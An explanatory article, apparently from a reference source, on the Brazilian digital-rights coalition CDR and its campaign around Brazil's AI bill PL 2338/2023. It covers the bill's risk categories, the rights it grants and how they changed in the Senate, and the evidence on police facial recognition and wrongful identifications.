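# Coalizão Direitos na Rede and Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

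## The coalition, its members and the bill

Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR, the Rights in the Network Coalition) is a Brazilian alliance of civil-society organisations and university research groups that defend digital rights. It formed in July 2016 to work on internet access, privacy and free expression, and since 2020 it has also campaigned on artificial intelligence (AI) regulation in Brazil. Its main concern in that area is PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill). The bill would ban some uses of AI, impose extra duties on others and give people enforceable rights when automated decisions affect them. The Senate passed it in December 2024, and in autumn 2026 it was still before the Chamber of Deputies.

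### Origins and members

The organisations behind CDR had already campaigned together as Marco Civil Já! ("Marco Civil now!"), pressing Congress to pass the Marco Civil, Brazil's internet law of 2014, as Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2023) recounts in a handbook on internet governance. Two years later they thought that law was under attack. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Rights in Network Coalition's Declaration*, which they launched in Porto Alegre on 13 July 2016, describes the threats they saw, without mentioning AI. Mobile operators were selling very small data allowances, exempting chosen apps from them and blocking access. A parliamentary inquiry into cybercrime had proposed bills that the founders thought dangerous to privacy, and a committee of the Chamber had just approved police access to subscriber records without a warrant. A new federal decree dealt with the sharing of government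 databases when Brazil had no data protection law.

The coalition spent much of the next few years on data protection. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2026) calls its own work "fundamental" to the passage of the LGPD, the general data protection law of 2018, and to the creation of the ANPD, the authority that enforces it. The experience shaped its later approach to AI, for which it held up the Marco Civil and the LGPD as the models to follow.

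Membership grew for seven years and has since shrunk. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Combater desinformação assegurando liberdade de expressão e privacidade* (2020), a note on a disinformation bill, puts membership at 38 organisations in May 2020. There were 51 by June 2022 and 56 by July 2023. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA, contribuições sobre o rol de direitos* (2025), a letter to deputies in August 2025, lists 53. The count in July 2026 was 43, so the description on Idec's website, "more than 50 organisations", is out of date. The 2026 list omits fifteen names from the 2025 list, including the consumer association PROTESTE and Instituto Igarapé, and adds five, including Childhood Brasil. CDR gave no explanation with the shorter list, which could reflect departures or only the removal of inactive members.

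Idec, a consumer-protection institute, has belonged to the coalition since its founding. Another member, Intervozes, campaigns for the right to communication. Data Privacy Brasil, LAPIN in Brasília, IP.rec in Recife and IRIS in Belo Horizonte are research organisations that specialise in technology law and policy, and they appear often in the AI debate. The coalition also includes university laboratories, community radio stations, the children's-rights institute Alana, Transparência Brasil and Wikimedia Brasil.

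CDR has an executive secretary (Fabricio Solagna in 2020 and 2022, Janaina Spode in 2025) and an AI working group with two coordinators, called focal points. In 2022 they were Cynthia Picolo of LAPIN and André Fernandes of IP.rec; in 2025 they were Paula Guedes, who also worked as a consultant, and Fernanda Rodrigues of IRIS. Members also do the drafting. Three LAPIN researchers, Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023), wrote CDR's technical note on the AI bill, and another member, Me Representa, reviewed it. The 2026 handbook describes the coalition's way of working as "horizontal and collaborative" but does not name a voting rule or a funder.

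Members also publish their own positions. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota Técnica* (2021) proposed its own wording for an earlier AI bill after the organisation's founder, Bruno Bioni, took part in a hearing in the Chamber. IRIS's *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial* (2022) went to the Senate in the same month as CDR's joint submission. Senado Federal's *Nota Informativa* (2022), a staff summary of the submissions, quotes IRIS, IP.rec and ITS-Rio (a member at the time) separately from the coalition, and the emphases differ. ITS-Rio wanted the law to concentrate on what is unique about AI's effects, while IRIS wanted to keep plain automation out of the definition of AI. A member's own paper is therefore weak evidence of what CDR as a whole wants.

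Outside Congress, CDR works through the Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), a 21-seat body that issues guidelines for the Brazilian internet and oversees the .br domain. Non-profit organisations elect four of its members every three years. In its *Plataforma em defesa dos direitos digitais* (2023), CDR presented three candidates, Bia Barbosa, Bianca Kremer and Rodolfo Avelino, and asked the committee to follow the AI bills closely. Barbosa and Kremer attended the committee's June 2026 meeting as councillors for the non-profit sector, according to CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 19 de junho de 2026* (2026). They sit for the whole sector and do not formally represent CDR.

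### From a law of principles to PL 2338

An ordinary bill in Brazil has to pass both houses of Congress. Under Article 65 of the Constitution, the second house can approve, reject or amend it. An approved bill goes to the president, who can sign or veto it, and a rejected bill fails. An amended bill returns to the house where it began, which can accept or refuse the changes but cannot write new ones. A substitute text, meaning a full replacement draft, counts as a set of amendments. PL 2338 began in the Senate, so any change the Chamber of Deputies makes goes back to the senators. Deputies can therefore take out what CDR won in the Senate, but senators can put it back.

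An earlier AI bill, PL 21/2020, went from the Chamber to the Senate. Deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced it in February 2020. The Chamber handled it under an urgency procedure and on 29 September 2021 approved a substitute text by Luísa Canziani, its rapporteur (the legislator who reports on a bill and proposes the text for the vote). The text was mostly a list of principles and guidelines. Azevedo and colleagues complain that the public had little part in the process. CDR's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025) dates the coalition's work on AI regulation to 2020.

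When PL 21/2020 reached the Senate, criticism of the bill led the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, to refer the subject to experts. The Commission of Jurists began work on 17 February 2022 with 18 members. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the lawyer Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. Its task was to draft a replacement for PL 21/2020 and two other AI bills, and it invited written submissions.

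In its submission of 30 June, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022) mainly complained that PL 21/2020 could not be enforced. The bill contained only principles, and CDR argued that a regulator would need obligations and penalties to have anything to supervise. CDR also objected that the Chamber's text made fault the general standard of liability, so a person harmed by an AI system would have to prove that the developer or operator was to blame. Azevedo and colleagues later explained that this is difficult because such systems are often unpredictable and hard to understand, even for the people who build them. CDR warned too that a special rule for AI could weaken the protection consumers already had under the Consumer Defence Code. It also worried that if a company's software fixed prices with competitors, the managers could plead that no human had ordered it.

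CDR asked the Commission to keep a clause that let developers train AI on copyrighted texts and databases, at least for research, development and innovation, and to extend it to other works such as images. It cited the immunologist Helder Nakaya, who used photographs of a parasite to train a system that could recognise it through an ordinary microscope. CDR argued that if every photograph had needed a licence, finding and paying the owners would probably have stopped the project.

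What the coalition wanted added was much longer. It asked for a ban on five uses whose risks it considered unacceptable:

- facial recognition in public spaces;
- predictive policing, which analyses data to flag suspicious situations;
- autonomous weapons;
- emotion recognition;
- social scoring, which rates people's trustworthiness from their conduct or personality and treats them worse as a result.

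A regulator would be able to add to the list. For other systems, CDR wanted binding transparency duties and rights to an explanation and to human review. It proposed that the law make anti-racism a condition for the lawful development and use of AI. It also wanted a system's effects on human rights assessed at the start of design, after development, after any substantial change, before purchase or use, and periodically afterwards. Affected groups would take part from the beginning, and the public would be able to read the results, within the limits of trade secrecy.

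CDR was less sure about the regulator. It doubted that Brazil should create a new authority for each new technology, but it feared that the law would not be enforced without an independent body with its own budget.

In the Senado Federal's summary of 102 submissions, most private-sector contributors praised the principles-based approach that CDR attacked. Abes, the software companies' association, called it the right one. Abranet, an internet industry association, noted that the principles of the Marco Civil and the LGPD already applied to AI, and warned of duplicate and contradictory obligations. Abranet's is the better argument, and CDR conceded part of it, since its own case on liability relied on an existing law, the Consumer Defence Code. CDR also acknowledged that the LGPD already provided for impact assessments, but argued that existing laws were not enough because AI's effects reach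 beyond personal data. It wanted the new law to include a broader assessment, covering human rights in general and harm to groups as well as individuals.

The Commission published its draft on 6 December 2022, after public hearings and a seminar with foreign specialists. Pacheco introduced it in the Senate as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023, and CDR issued a letter of support the following month. In August, Azevedo and colleagues praised the text for combining risk-based and rights-based regulation, but asked for more work on facial recognition, excessive risk and the choice of authority.

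### The bill as Pacheco introduced it

The article numbers below follow Pacheco (2023), *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*. The text the Senate passed in December 2024 is numbered differently.

The bill covers suppliers, who develop AI systems, and operators, who use them in any non-personal activity. Before a system goes on the market or into service, its supplier must classify its risk (Article 13). The authority can overrule the classification, which matters because the supplier benefits from a low one.

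Articles 14 to 16 cover excessive risk, the category for prohibited uses. Article 14 bans systems that induce people to harm themselves, either through subliminal techniques or by exploiting the vulnerabilities of particular groups. It also bans public authorities from using scores to rank people for access to goods, services and public policies in an "illegitimate or disproportionate" way. Article 15 restricts remote biometric identification by the police but allows exceptions.

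Article 17 lists 14 purposes that count as high risk, which means the bill allows them but imposes extra duties. They include school admissions, recruitment and dismissal, access to essential services, credit scoring, medical applications, the administration of justice, criminal investigation and border control. Under Article 18, the authority can add to the lists of excessive and high-risk uses after public consultation, as CDR had asked.

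The bill only partly adopted the five bans the coalition wanted. It banned social scoring only for public authorities, and with a qualification. It classified several forms of predictive policing as high-risk, which left them legal. It required only that people be told about emotion recognition (Article 7), although the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities would cover some uses. Autonomous weapons are on neither the banned list nor the high-risk list.

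Credit scoring, for example, is high risk under the bill, so a bank that builds and runs its own scoring system has to document it, keep automatic logs, test its accuracy and check its data for discriminatory bias (Articles 19 and 20). The bank also has to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of the system's effects on people's rights and of the measures that limit the harm, and share it with the authority (Article 22). The assessment's conclusions are public, apart from trade secrets (Article 26). The bank has to tell loan applicants in advance that the decision is automated and what kinds of personal data it uses (Article 7). If the bank refuses a loan, the applicant can ask for the main factors behind the decision, free of charge, and the bank has 15 days to answer, which it can extend once (Article 8). The applicant can also contest the decision (Article 9) and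 ask for a human to review it (Article 10). The bank can skip human review only if it proves that such review is impossible, and it then has to reanalyse the decision by some other effective means.

Article 21 also requires public bodies to hold a public consultation before they use a high-risk system, and to stop using it if they cannot remove or substantially reduce the risks found in the impact assessment.

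The bill's liability rules differ greatly from those in PL 21/2020. Article 27 makes suppliers and operators of high-risk and excessive-risk systems liable without proof of fault, in proportion to their part in the damage. For all other systems, the bill presumes fault and the company has to disprove it. CDR had asked for a change of this kind, but the Commission received 102 submissions, so nobody can say how much the coalition influenced the result.

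Oversight was the least finished part of the bill. Article 32 required the federal government to designate a "competent authority" but didn't specify which. This authority could issue rules, investigate and punish, and would also promote the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Strategy (EBIA), which the government had adopted in April 2021. Under Article 36, it could issue a warning, impose a fine of up to R$50 million per infringement, suspend a system temporarily or permanently, or forbid a company to process particular databases. For a private company, fines were also capped at 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil in the previous year.

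## The campaign for a law based on rights and levels of risk

### What CDR wanted in 2023

CDR's technical note of August 2023 backed PL 2338 but asked for many changes. The coalition wanted everyone affected by an AI system to have basic rights, whatever the system's level of risk, and companies and public bodies to take on more duties as the risk rose. Azevedo and colleagues welcomed the rights in Pacheco's text mainly because they covered every system, not only the high-risk ones. This matters because a list of high-risk uses will always miss some, and suppliers classify their own products. If rights depended on the classification, people harmed by a wrongly classified system would have no rights to invoke.

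According to the note, the text gave those rights to too few people. Article 7 promised information before a person contracts or uses a system, which covers customers but not someone who walks past a facial-recognition camera or whose bank runs a credit profile on her. CDR's amendment extended the right to anyone who interacts with a system or whose personal data it processes. A new definition would cover groups as well as individuals, including those affected indirectly. The precedent was the Consumer Defence Code, which protects groups of consumers even when nobody can identify each member.

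Developers often answer demands for explanation by calling their systems black boxes. The note presents this partly as an excuse for keeping trade secrets. It argues more convincingly that an auditor can test whether a system is lawful without tracing how it reached each result, for instance by checking whether the training data underrepresent Black people. CDR therefore wanted the regulator to be able to audit any system regardless of trade secrets, and to accredit universities and civil-society groups to take part. Outsiders had already found some well-known failures. The US news organisation ProPublica showed that COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, was biased against Black people. Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping software favoured white faces.

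Although CDR had attacked PL 21/2020 for containing only principles, it accepted a role for voluntary codes. Article 30 of PL 2338 let companies write codes of good practice and let the regulator treat adherence as a sign of good faith when setting penalties. CDR wanted to limit that benefit to companies that could prove they had put the code into effect. Otherwise, a company could sign a code, ignore it and still get a lighter penalty.

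Some other requests went beyond individual rights. CDR wanted developers to publish how much energy and water their systems consume. It cited a Google data centre in Uruguay that could use up to 7.6 million litres of water on a summer day, the amount 55,000 people drink and use at home. It also wanted regulators and researchers to have access to the training data of generative AI (systems that produce text or images), and it wanted reports on the pay and conditions of the people who label that data. The note does not estimate the cost of these measures.

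### A refused benefit, step by step

Suppose a welfare agency uses software to decide who qualifies for an income benefit, and the software refuses a woman because it has matched her with someone else's wages. Under the bill as Pacheco introduced it, with the changes CDR wanted, her case would go as follows.

This system is high risk because Article 17 lists systems that assess eligibility for public assistance and social security. If the agency built the software itself, it has the duties of both supplier and operator. The note gives the similar example of a city health department that develops its own system for data on dengue patients.

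The agency has to assess the system's impact and consult the public before using it. CDR wanted it to post the whole assessment on its website, not only the conclusions, along with the supplier's name, the price, the kinds of data used, who can see personal data and how to contest a decision. If trade secrecy protected the software, the agency would still have to disclose the type of algorithm and the input and output variables, and commission regular outside audits. A lawyer or journalist could then learn, before anyone had been refused, that the system relies on wage records.

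The woman asks the agency to explain the main factors behind the refusal. CDR wanted the answer to be in plain language and to contain enough for her to spot a violation of her rights. It also warned of "opacity through transparency", where an organisation hands over so much material that nobody can read it.

She now knows that the problem is an incorrect wage record and can contest the decision with proof of her real income. The LGPD already gives her the right to have the record corrected.

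The right to human review lets the person affected ask for an official to look at the case again. Article 5 of the bill, which lists the rights in brief, referred to human "determination" and "participation" in decisions. CDR wanted to add "review", partly to match Article 20 of the LGPD, under which people can ask for a review of automated decisions.

She might also sue for the months she went without money. She would not have to prove fault, but each company or agency would be liable only for its own part in the damage. Azevedo and colleagues objected that a victim can hardly work out which developer or user in a long chain did what. They also disliked the presumption of fault for lower-risk systems, because it still left fault as the general standard.

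The individual remedies work in this case because the woman knows that her refusal was automated and has the time to complain. If the same faulty match had cut off thousands of people, most would probably never appeal. CDR's proposals for publication and outside audits would help them more than the right to an explanation.

### Redrafting in the Senate

A temporary Senate committee on AI, the CTIA, took over the bill, with Carlos Viana as chair and Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur. Gomes circulated a preliminary draft in April 2024 and presented his report on 18 June, when senators asked for more time to study it.

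CDR generally supported the June text. Paula Guedes spoke for its AI working group at a hearing on 2 July, recorded in Senado Federal's *18ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). She welcomed a total ban on autonomous weapons, which Pacheco's text had lacked, and the "return" of the list of high-risk uses. Her two serious criticisms were that the text allowed exceptions for police use of live facial recognition and that it had dropped credit scoring from the high-risk list. Guedes wanted credit scoring restored because people need credit to exercise many other rights and because research had found discrimination in automated lending.

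Gomes read a revised text on 4 July, but Viana postponed the vote planned for that month. On 8 July, CDR published an open letter, *Defendendo uma legislação brasileira de IA que proteja direitos* ("Defending a Brazilian AI law that protects rights"), and it campaigned under the hashtag #IAQueQueremos ("the AI we want"). In the campaign leaflet *A Inteligência Artificial já está afetando a todos*, CDR matched articles of the July draft to rights and gave examples of people AI had already harmed. Among them were schoolgirls in Rio de Janeiro and Recife whose classmates had used an AI tool to make fake nude pictures of them.

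At least one of the leaflet's examples is wrong. According to the leaflet, an insurer's system mistakenly denied treatment to 90% of its elderly customers. The Ars Technica story it links to is about a lawsuit that alleged a 90% error rate, which is not the share of customers denied treatment.

### The objections and CDR's reply

The National Confederation of Industry (CNI), Google and Meta were among the bill's main opponents, Brasil de Fato reported shortly before the committee vote. Technology companies argued that the rules would hold back innovation and the businesses that depend on it. The CNI agreed and also wanted the protections for workers removed, Jonas Valente and Helena Martins of the communication-rights group Diracom wrote in an opinion article for Brasil de Fato in late November 2024. Both were critics of the industry lobby, so their account of its position is not neutral.

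At the July hearing, Wagner Meira Júnior, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, made the most detailed case about cost. He thought the June text was much better than the one he had seen the previous October, but he doubted that developers could comply with it. AI systems change constantly, sometimes more than once a day, yet Article 32 of the draft seemed to him to require a ten-year guarantee, and he asked which version it would cover. He also could not see how the law would deal with the many Brazilian products that run on foreign systems such as ChatGPT. An explanation that satisfies one user may mean nothing to another, he argued, and a full one might expose personal data or a company's intellectual property. An impact assessment would never end if it had to follow every change to a system. Meira feared that supervising a system could cost more than running it.

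Senator Izalci Lucas, a former science secretary, told the committee he had focused on keeping restrictions on technological development out of the bill, because Brazil would otherwise come to depend on what other countries produced.

Industry's third objection was overlap with existing rules. Banks already answer to the Central Bank and medical device makers to the health regulator, so a general AI authority could give them a second set of instructions. Rodrigo Badaró, who spoke for the Brazilian Bar Association at the same hearing, thought the greater danger was having no general law. Courts, prosecutors and audit bodies were already writing or discussing their own AI rules, and he expected states and cities to follow.

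Guedes said regulation and innovation were not in conflict. Companies had also warned of such a conflict over the Consumer Defence Code in the early 1990s, she said, but Brazil had not fallen behind. According to a European Commission study of the EU's AI Act that she cited, only 5% to 15% of systems would count as high risk. She said the extra cost would be close to zero in sectors with similar existing obligations and 5% to 10% elsewhere. She also pointed to the bill's incentives for small companies and startups.

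Guedes's figures are evidence against the claim that the bill would burden the whole industry, though they are estimates for a European law with different categories, and she did not say what the 5% to 10% was a percentage of. They do not resolve Meira's concern about the few systems that would need constant reassessment. Guedes also said that anyone so afraid of governance duties must be developing technology irresponsibly. That was unfair to critics like Meira, who accepted the bill's aims but doubted that its methods would work.

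### What changed between the drafts

By November the industry had gained influence. Valente and Martins wrote that the federal government, which had quietly supported the bill, had begun to favour a weaker text after the economic and industry ministries joined the talks. Their article was personal, not a CDR statement. Gomes read a new version on 28 November and made further changes on 5 December, which he explained in Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024).

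The November text widened the exemptions, allowing lighter obligations for projects that encourage innovation and research in industry, projects "of public interest", and projects that serve the priorities of industrial and technology policy. Valente and Martins thought these phrases could cover many kinds of system, and the wording is broad enough that a benefits system like the one in the example above could easily count as a project of public interest. In December Gomes refused an amendment to widen the law's exceptions again, because he thought the one for research and development was already wide.

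The rules on assessment also became looser. The preliminary assessment of a system's risk was compulsory in Pacheco's text but only a "good practice" by December. Gomes said he had relaxed the rules considerably out of respect for economic freedom, and he accepted parts of ten amendments to remove what he called excessive requirements for impact assessments. Under the text the Senate passed, the developer or the organisation using a high-risk system must still do an impact assessment, depending on its role in the supply chain. But a company that skips the preliminary assessment may never establish that its system is high risk. In July, Guedes had defended the preliminary assessment against critics who called it prior censorship, saying that it blocked nothing and only determined which obligations applied.

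CDR's side did better on regulators' power to add uses to the high-risk list. Companies had pressed for a closed list, which would have left any new use outside the stricter rules until Congress changed the law. Gomes kept the list open, arguing that a closed one would soon be out of date and would give an unfair advantage to companies whose risky products were not on it. In return, regulators would have to give fuller reasons for adding a use. Gomes also deleted risks to democracy and free expression from the criteria for adding uses and took online platforms' recommender systems off the list.

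Workers lost the most in the November text, which dropped most of the article on them. The cuts included the guarantee of human review for automated decisions about workers and the requirement for rules to limit mass job losses from AI, which CDR had praised in its leaflet on the July draft. Senator Humberto Costa protested on 5 December that app workers already lose their accounts without knowing why, and that automated hiring and firing would spread the problem. Gomes rejected three amendments on the subject, saying that the text offered minimum guarantees to guide public policy and that the government should develop the rest. He accepted language encouraging training programmes.

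The rights themselves also changed, though less visibly. Pacheco's text gave everyone affected by an AI system the right to an explanation. By December, Article 6, which contains that right, applied only to people affected by high-risk systems. Someone refused a benefit, for example, would have a right to an explanation only if the agency's system counted as high risk. The bill therefore lost much of the breadth that CDR had praised in 2023.

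Gomes gave industry most of what it wanted on regulatory overlap. Sector regulators would supervise AI in their own fields, and the central authority would step in only where an activity had no regulator. But he rejected a proposal to give employers' confederations, such as the CNI, seats in the new national system for AI regulation. He said the system was meant to coordinate public bodies and did not represent interest groups.

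### The Senate votes

The committee approved the text on 5 December 2024, and the full Senate passed the bill on 10 December. By then the former opponents had largely reached agreement. In the committee, Gomes thanked the banks' federation Febraban, the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp, CDR and the CNI for their support, and said the CNI had indicated that it agreed with the text.

CDR's support came with reservations. André Fernandes, director of IP.rec and a member of the coalition, had told Brasil de Fato a few days earlier that the bill's controls were "partially sufficient". He said that much had moved out of the high-risk category and that many binding rules had become good practices. He thought stronger governance was needed because of the damage AI had already done. The coalition still had good reason to back the text, since it kept enforceable duties and an open list of high-risk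 uses, neither of which PL 21/2020 had offered.

### The bill in the Chamber

The Chamber of Deputies set up a Special Commission on the bill in May 2025, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. In August CDR sent deputies a series of short briefs, including one on the list of rights and one on risk classification. These were the two parts of the bill that the Senate had weakened, and a substitute text could weaken them further or repair them.

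Ribeiro had still not published a report by 10 December 2025, a year after the Senate vote. That day 49 organisations, not all of them members of CDR, released an open letter complaining about the unpublished report and about hearings they considered unbalanced. The first complaint is more serious because, until a rapporteur publishes a text, only those with access to the negotiations can propose changes to its wording.

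Six months later the report was still unfinished. On 9 June 2026 the president of the Chamber, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). He also mentioned a procedural block on the Chamber's agenda and the need to talk first to the Senate, to which an amended bill would return. If the two houses reached an agreement first, their leaders could settle the main compromises before the public saw the text.

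In July the vote was postponed until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). The Chamber then approved a separate bill on competition in digital markets, which Motta celebrated on 3 December (Câmara dos Deputados, *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*). As of early December 2026, no vote on PL 2338 had been reported.

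## Facial recognition in public security

Police use of facial recognition keeps growing while PL 2338 is pending in the Chamber. The Centre for Studies on Security and Citizenship (CESeC), at Candido Mendes University in Rio de Janeiro, and the federal public defenders' office counted 376 active projects in May 2025. Almost 83 million people were potentially under watch, Rodrigues reported in *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025). CESeC's coordinator, Pablo Nunes, told the Special Commission in his presentation *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas* that the totals had risen to 442 projects and 87 million people by 30 September. Both population figures are estimates of how many people might be watched, not how many had their faces scanned.

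In a typical system, cameras pick out faces in a crowd and software compares each one with a database of wanted people. If the similarity passes a set level, the police get an alert. Since 2019 a Justice Ministry ordinance has let states pay for such systems from the National Public Security Fund.

### The campaign for a ban

Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Take My Face Out of Your Sights") is a civil-society campaign for a total ban on facial recognition in public security. It set out its demands in an open letter dated 8 March 2022. CDR, CESeC and several CDR members, including Idec, Intervozes and LAPIN, signed the letter. Groups from outside digital rights also signed, including associations of street vendors and sex workers in Pernambuco.

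CDR belongs to the campaign and has provided staff and published material for it. On 20 June 2022, CDR's executive secretary emailed the coalition's open letter, *Carta aberta pelo banimento total do uso das tecnologias digitais* (2022), to the Commission of Jurists. The Senate's mail filter marked the email as possible spam. That December, CDR published the campaign's guide for lawyers, *Miniguia para juristas sobre o uso de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2022), by Horrara Moreira, a lawyer who has coordinated the campaign.

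The campaign wants every level of government to ban facial recognition in public security, including its use under contracts with private companies. It wants governments to stop existing projects, help people whose rights they have violated to seek redress, and publish reports with the number of arrests and the rates of false matches. It also wants companies to refuse to supply the systems and banks to refuse to finance them. It asks public defenders, prosecutors and the ANPD to support a ban, in court if necessary.

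The campaign rejects a moratorium, which would let police resume using facial recognition once the software improved, because it thinks even a system without errors would violate people's rights. To find a few wanted people, the police have to scan everyone who passes, and people who expect to be identified may stay away from protests. Better accuracy on Black or transgender people would also make them easier to track. Because this argument doesn't depend on error rates, the poor Brazilian data don't weaken it. It will not persuade someone who thinks a scan does little harm if it produces no match and the police keep no data.

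### Wrongful identification

Moreira collected cases in which police acted on a false match. In Rio de Janeiro in 2019, cameras matched a woman with a convicted murderer who was already in prison. Officers took her to the station and released her only after relatives brought her identity document. In Salvador in 2020, police stopped a disabled 25-year-old man over a robbery, and his mother said an officer held a gun to his head. José Domingos Leitão, a bricklayer from Piauí, spent three days in custody in 2021 because police in the Federal District had mistaken him for a card fraudster.

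CESeC found 24 documented failures of facial recognition between 2019 and April 2025. That is a minimum, because nobody has to report a wrongful stop and most brief ones never make the news. A CESeC study of policing at Rio's Maracanã stadium in 2019 found that seven of the 11 people detained with the help of the technology had been misidentified, though the sample is too small to support a general error rate.

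### How a small error rate produces mostly false alerts

A hypothetical example shows why false alerts are so common. Suppose cameras at a festival scan 100,000 faces, 10 of which belong to wanted people. If the software recognises 90% of wanted people, it finds 9 of them. If it wrongly matches only 0.1% of the other 99,990 people, it also produces about 100 false alerts.

The police therefore receive about 109 alerts, and about 92% of them are wrong, even though the supplier could truthfully advertise a false-match rate of 0.1%. Better software would reduce the number of false alerts, but because so few people in the crowd are wanted, a false-match rate of 0.01% would still produce about 10 false alerts for every 9 correct ones.

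At the 2019 Micareta, a street carnival in Feira de Santana, Bahia, cameras captured more than 1.3 million faces and generated 903 alerts, about 0.07% of the faces. Police carried out 18 warrants and arrested 15 people. Alex Hercog and Paulo Victor Melo of Intervozes wrote in Brasil de Fato that over 96% of the alerts led to no police action, and Moreira's guide puts the successful share at 3.6%. Both percentages seem to add the warrants to the arrests (33 of 903). If the 15 people were arrested on those same warrants, the successful share was about 2%. However, an alert without an arrest is not always a false match, since officers can lose a person in a crowd.

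CDR's open letter of December 2025 claims that Black people have been detained through systems with "error rates of over 90 percent in false correspondence" (English version, Transparência Brasil, *Open letter*, 2025). The signatories credit surveys by state public defenders, a project of the Institute for the Defence of the Right to Defence (IDDD) and the Criminal Justice Network, but name no document.

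The claim probably conflates two statistics from 2019. One is the share of facial recognition alerts at Feira de Santana that led to nothing. The other is the racial breakdown of people arrested, from *Retratos da Violência*, a study by the Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a network that monitors public security. The network found 151 arrests in four states by following the press and official police channels, as Nunes explained to Brasil de Fato. Where it could establish race from records or photographs, 90.5% of those arrested were Black. Neither figure means that the software misidentifies 90% of the people it scans, or that 90% of the people arrested were innocent. CDR should correct the sentence, because a deputy who checks it may stop trusting the better evidence around it.

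### Evidence of racial discrimination

The finding that 90.5% of those arrested were Black is serious, but it doesn't measure the software's accuracy. Bahia accounted for 51.7% of the arrests, and most of its residents are Black. A fair test would account for this and also compare those arrested with the people on the warrant list. If discriminatory policing produced that list, even perfectly accurate software will reproduce the discrimination.

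In the same interview, Nunes said that facial recognition speeds up a justice system that has long punished Black people more than white people. Drug trafficking and robbery each accounted for 24% of the arrests and police stops, and he described nearly all the traffickers as small dealers.

CDR also claims that the software makes more mistakes with Black faces, citing a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. *Gender Shades* found such disparities in commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, which is a different task from matching a face with a warrant. Nunes told deputies that studies from 2025 still find bias despite advances in the technology. If half the people at the invented festival were Black and the software wrongly matched them twice as often as the others, they would account for two-thirds of the false alerts.

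Outsiders can't easily measure such a gap in Brazil. Miguel (2026) complains in *Smart Sampa samba em seus erros* that São Paulo's camera programme, Smart Sampa, is a "black box", so nobody knows whether it repeats the racism of the police. Every case in Moreira's guide involved a Black or other non-white person, but the campaign chose the cases, so they may not be representative.

### The rule in three drafts

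Article 15 of Pacheco's 2023 bill allowed police to use continuous remote biometric identification in public spaces only if Congress first passed a specific federal law and a judge authorised the use in connection with an individual criminal case. It limited this use to prosecuting crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, finding victims or missing people, and catching offenders in the act.

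Gomes's draft of April 2024 relaxed Pacheco's limits on real-time remote biometric identification, which matches people's faces or other bodily features against a database as they pass a camera. The draft looked tougher because it began by prohibiting the practice, but it dropped the requirement for a federal law and added an exception for arrest warrants. It also required a judge's prior authorisation only for investigations, whereas Pacheco's text had required it for every use.

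The Senate kept this structure in December. Article 13 of its text lists the technology among the prohibited, excessive-risk uses, with four exceptions:

- criminal investigations, if a judge has given reasoned authorisation in advance, there is reasonable evidence against the suspect, no other means of proof is available and the offence is not a minor one;
- searches for crime victims and missing people, or a serious and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety;
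- offenders caught in the act of a crime that carries more than two years in prison, provided that the police tell a judge immediately;
- the recapture of escaped defendants, and the enforcement of arrest warrants and other restrictions ordered by a court.

The duty to tell a judge immediately was new. The other conditions differed little from those in the April draft.

### What CDR asked senators to remove

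On 9 May 2024 Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) sent Gomes a joint submission with the Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira campaign, the Criminal Justice Network, the criminal-law institute IBCCRIM, the group Complexos and a research group at the public defenders' national school. The groups wanted to delete all four exceptions and the safeguards attached to them, leaving a one-sentence ban. They argued that cameras would still scan everyone in the area under any of the exceptions. They also mentioned a case in Sergipe, where police mistakenly escorted a football supporter out of a full stadium and the state then dropped the system.

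The groups had more success with two other requests about prohibited uses. They asked senators to ban the development and distribution of such systems as well as their use, and to ban all autonomous weapons, some of which the April draft had allowed under human control. The Senate text bans the development of such systems and prohibits autonomous weapons.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) proposed wording narrower than the campaign's demand. In the submission, it criticised biometric surveillance "in real time or not", but its proposed article covered only real-time systems. It would still have been legal for police to compare recorded footage with photographs in their files, which is how they wrongly linked Eduardo Wendel Pereira dos Santos to a bus robbery in the Federal District. In its August 2025 brief on risk classification, CDR again deleted the exceptions but limited the ban to public-security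 purposes. Read literally, this would exempt shops and stadium owners from a prohibition that the Senate text applies to everyone.

### Why the exceptions could legalise existing systems

CDR says the exceptions would "regularise" much of what the police already do. The exception for arrest warrants makes this convincing. Bahia's cameras use the National Council of Justice's database of arrest warrants, so a judge has already ordered the arrest of everyone the system looks for. But each warrant authorises police to detain one person, and the cameras have to scan everyone who passes to find that person. Since thousands of warrants are open at any time, a state could use this exception to keep its cameras running permanently.

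The exception also has no minimum level of seriousness. Pimenta's *Reconhecimento facial ajuda a prender mais de 6,4 mil foragidos na Bahia* (2026) reports that the 2,000th wanted person located in Bahia in 2026 owed maintenance payments.

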